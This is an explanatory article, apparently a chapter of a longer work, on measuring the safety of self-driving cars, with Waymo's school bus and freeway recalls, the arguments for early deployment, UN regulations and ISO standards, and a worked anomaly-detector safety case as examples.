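Engineers could instead measure something more common, such as hard braking. If it happened 100 times per million miles, 15 million miles for each half would be enough to detect a 10% change. But an anomaly detector might make the car brake hard more often and still prevent crashes, so less hard braking wouldn't necessarily mean a safer car. The European Commission has tested other indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88%, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 83%. Engineers could use these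 indicators to check whether the cars get into fewer dangerous situations, but they would still need evidence that reducing those situations prevents crashes.

Simulation offers a quicker comparison. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Running the same scenes with the anomaly detector switched off would show how many of those results depend on the detector, as long as the simulator reproduced fog and glare realistically.

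### How a new prediction method caused the school bus recall

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall report it filed with NHTSA, this caused no problem around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed the component that predicts what other road users will do.

With the new method, a car could stop correctly for a school bus with its red lights flashing, but the software could then calculate that the car was in the bus's way and move it while the bus was still stopped. Waymo did not report whether the new method was more accurate on average, but an average accuracy score would probably have missed this problem, which arose from how another part of the software used the predictions.

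Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. It decided on a fix on 30 October and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. The new software prioritises staying still for the bus over getting out of its way. This rule still works when the prediction is wrong, provided the car recognises the bus and its signals.

The August release may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents in that city since May, which was before the release. In Austin, the school district listed 19 since the start of the school year. Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT, in *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), that he believed the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin district said at least five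 violations came after the claimed fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said most of the school bus incidents had occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for part of that period and a car can illegally pass a bus without being cited.

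Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus defect, so the defect would not have appeared in the crash figures. A low crash rate is weak evidence that a car behaves safely in a rare situation where a mistake could kill a child.

### Closed freeways

Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, where the company began offering driverless rides in November 2025. It stopped freeway rides in May 2026 while it worked on the software, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco.

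After Waymo resumed freeway driving, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame in November. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions after the May incidents.

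Waymo also paused driverless freeway service in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed two more recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still developing a remedy for that problem. The other covers intersections where a police officer directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

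Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the closed-lane incidents, but California acted anyway because of the danger to construction workers. Measuring the rate of rare crashes takes so many miles that a regulator relying on the crash record alone would often act too late.

### Deploying before the cars are nearly perfect

Some researchers argue that regulators can also be too cautious. Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation made the best-known version of this argument in a 2017 study. Waymo, which benefits from the study's conclusion, describes it as comparing two options: releasing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, or waiting several years for much safer ones. The study found that early release could prevent more harm.

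Suppose human drivers would kill 1,000 people a year on trips that automated cars could take over. Today's automated cars would kill 900 a year on those trips, and those available in ten years would kill 100. Switching now would save 100 lives a year for ten years, or 1,000 in total.

The result can reverse if early deployment delays the better cars. Each year of delay costs 800 lives, so a delay of more than 1.25 years cancels the benefit. In general, early deployment saves more lives when

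$$T\,s_{\text{now}}>D\,(s_{\text{later}}-s_{\text{now}})$$

where $T$ is the wait for the better cars, $D$ is the extra delay that early deployment causes, and $s$ is the number of lives each kind of car saves per year. $D$ could be negative if experience on the road helps engineers improve the cars faster.

A delay is plausible, because Teoh and colleagues note that the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down Uber's and Cruise's programmes. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies are open about safety. It also quotes Dave Cortese, a California state senator, who said before he knew about the freeway service that Waymo was "risking the ultimate tragedy" by expanding so fast.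 In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the association of state highway safety officials complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

A more serious objection is that nobody can tell in advance whether a car is slightly safer. To have an 80% chance of showing a 10% reduction in fatal crashes, a fleet would need to drive about 54 billion miles, which would take 270 years at Waymo's current pace. This is a strong objection to deploying a new system because of a small expected gain, but a much weaker one to Waymo on city streets, where the measured reduction in injuries is large.

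The argument also rests on the total number of lives saved, regardless of whose they are. Early deployment could save many drivers and passengers while putting children at bus stops or construction workers in more danger, though neither group agreed to this. A regulator could accept early deployment in general and still refuse it on particular roads, as California has done.

Extra driving is a smaller concern for a car as safe as Waymo's. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. Waymo understates this when it says that total driving would have to rise by over 80%.

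### What the rules ask for

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human driver and poses no unreasonable risk. They must support this with simulations, track tests and road trials, let auditors examine how they manage safety, and keep monitoring the cars after sale.

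In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explains that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Under that approach, a manufacturer has to choose its own targets and defend them, rather than simply show that its calibration error is below 5% or its AUROC above 95%. The thresholds in the draft guidance described in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) determine which incidents a manufacturer must report.

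Regulators have good reason to avoid a fixed pass mark, because a perfectly calibrated network or a detector with a high AUROC can still be of little use in a car. But without pass marks, regulation depends heavily on how well an authority can judge a manufacturer's argument. In papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK has pointed out that Regulation No. 185 doesn't provide for assessing some of its requirements. Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard for investigators to explain after a crash. In the US, NHTSA is updating its guidance on safety cases and other topics, but that guidance is voluntary.

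Three technical standards give developers more detail:

- ISO 21448 deals with harm from a system that works as designed but can't handle a situation, such as a camera network that misses a trailer in fog. The developer searches for such situations and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.
- ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles. Developers work out what an AI component must do from the hazards that the whole vehicle could cause.
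- UL 4600 lists what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover, without setting pass marks for performance.

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about robustness but just as vague about how much is enough. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no number and does not mention calibration or anomaly detection. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

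Article 15 of the EU AI Act has little direct effect on cars. Vehicles already need approval under separate EU laws, and the Act leaves most of its high-risk duties for AI in those vehicles to be added to those laws. A carmaker would therefore deal with robustness mainly through vehicle approval.

### An anomaly detector in a safety case

Suppose a developer wants to argue that its car is unlikely to hit an unfamiliar obstacle in its lane. In a test, the anomaly detector flags 950 of 1,000 such obstacles. To use this result in a safety case, the developer must connect it to collisions:

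$$\text{collisions per mile}=h\,m\,\big[d+(1-d)f\big]$$

Here $h$ is how often an unfamiliar obstacle blocks the lane, $m$ is the share of these obstacles that the ordinary classifier misses, $d$ is the share of those misses that the detector also misses, and $f$ is the share of alarms after which the car fails to stop in time. With one obstacle per million miles, $m$ = 10%, $d$ = 5% and $f$ = 10%, the car would have 14.5 collisions per billion miles, compared with 100 without the detector.

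The size of the test adds little uncertainty. If the detector catches 93.5% of obstacles, the bottom of the 95% interval, the estimate rises to about 16 collisions per billion miles. The larger problem is that the test measured the detector on all unfamiliar obstacles, while $d$ concerns only those that the classifier misses. If the detector uses the same features as the classifier, it might get the same test result and still miss half of those the classifier misses. The estimate would then be 55 collisions per billion miles, nearly four times the original estimate.

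The test also leaves other assumptions unproved:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The test obstacles resemble those on the road | The test includes no overturned trailers in fog | Recordings from new places and weather |
| The alarm comes early enough | The detector flags the trailer only at 20 metres | Distance at the first alarm, at real speeds |
| Stopping is safe | A lorry is close behind | Tests of the whole car in traffic |
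| False alarms are tolerable | Needless stops lead engineers to raise the threshold | Alarms per thousand miles of ordinary driving |
| The result survives software updates | A new planner responds differently to alarms | Repeated tests of the whole car for each release |

Tesla's degradation detection system failed in some of the same crashes as FSD itself. Separate tests of the detector and the classifier could miss such joint failures, so the developer should test them together.

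Monitoring after deployment can check the final estimate. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year would have, on average, about three of these collisions a year at the lower rate and 11 at the higher one. A year's record could therefore reveal a serious mistake in the safety case, but only after the collisions had happened.
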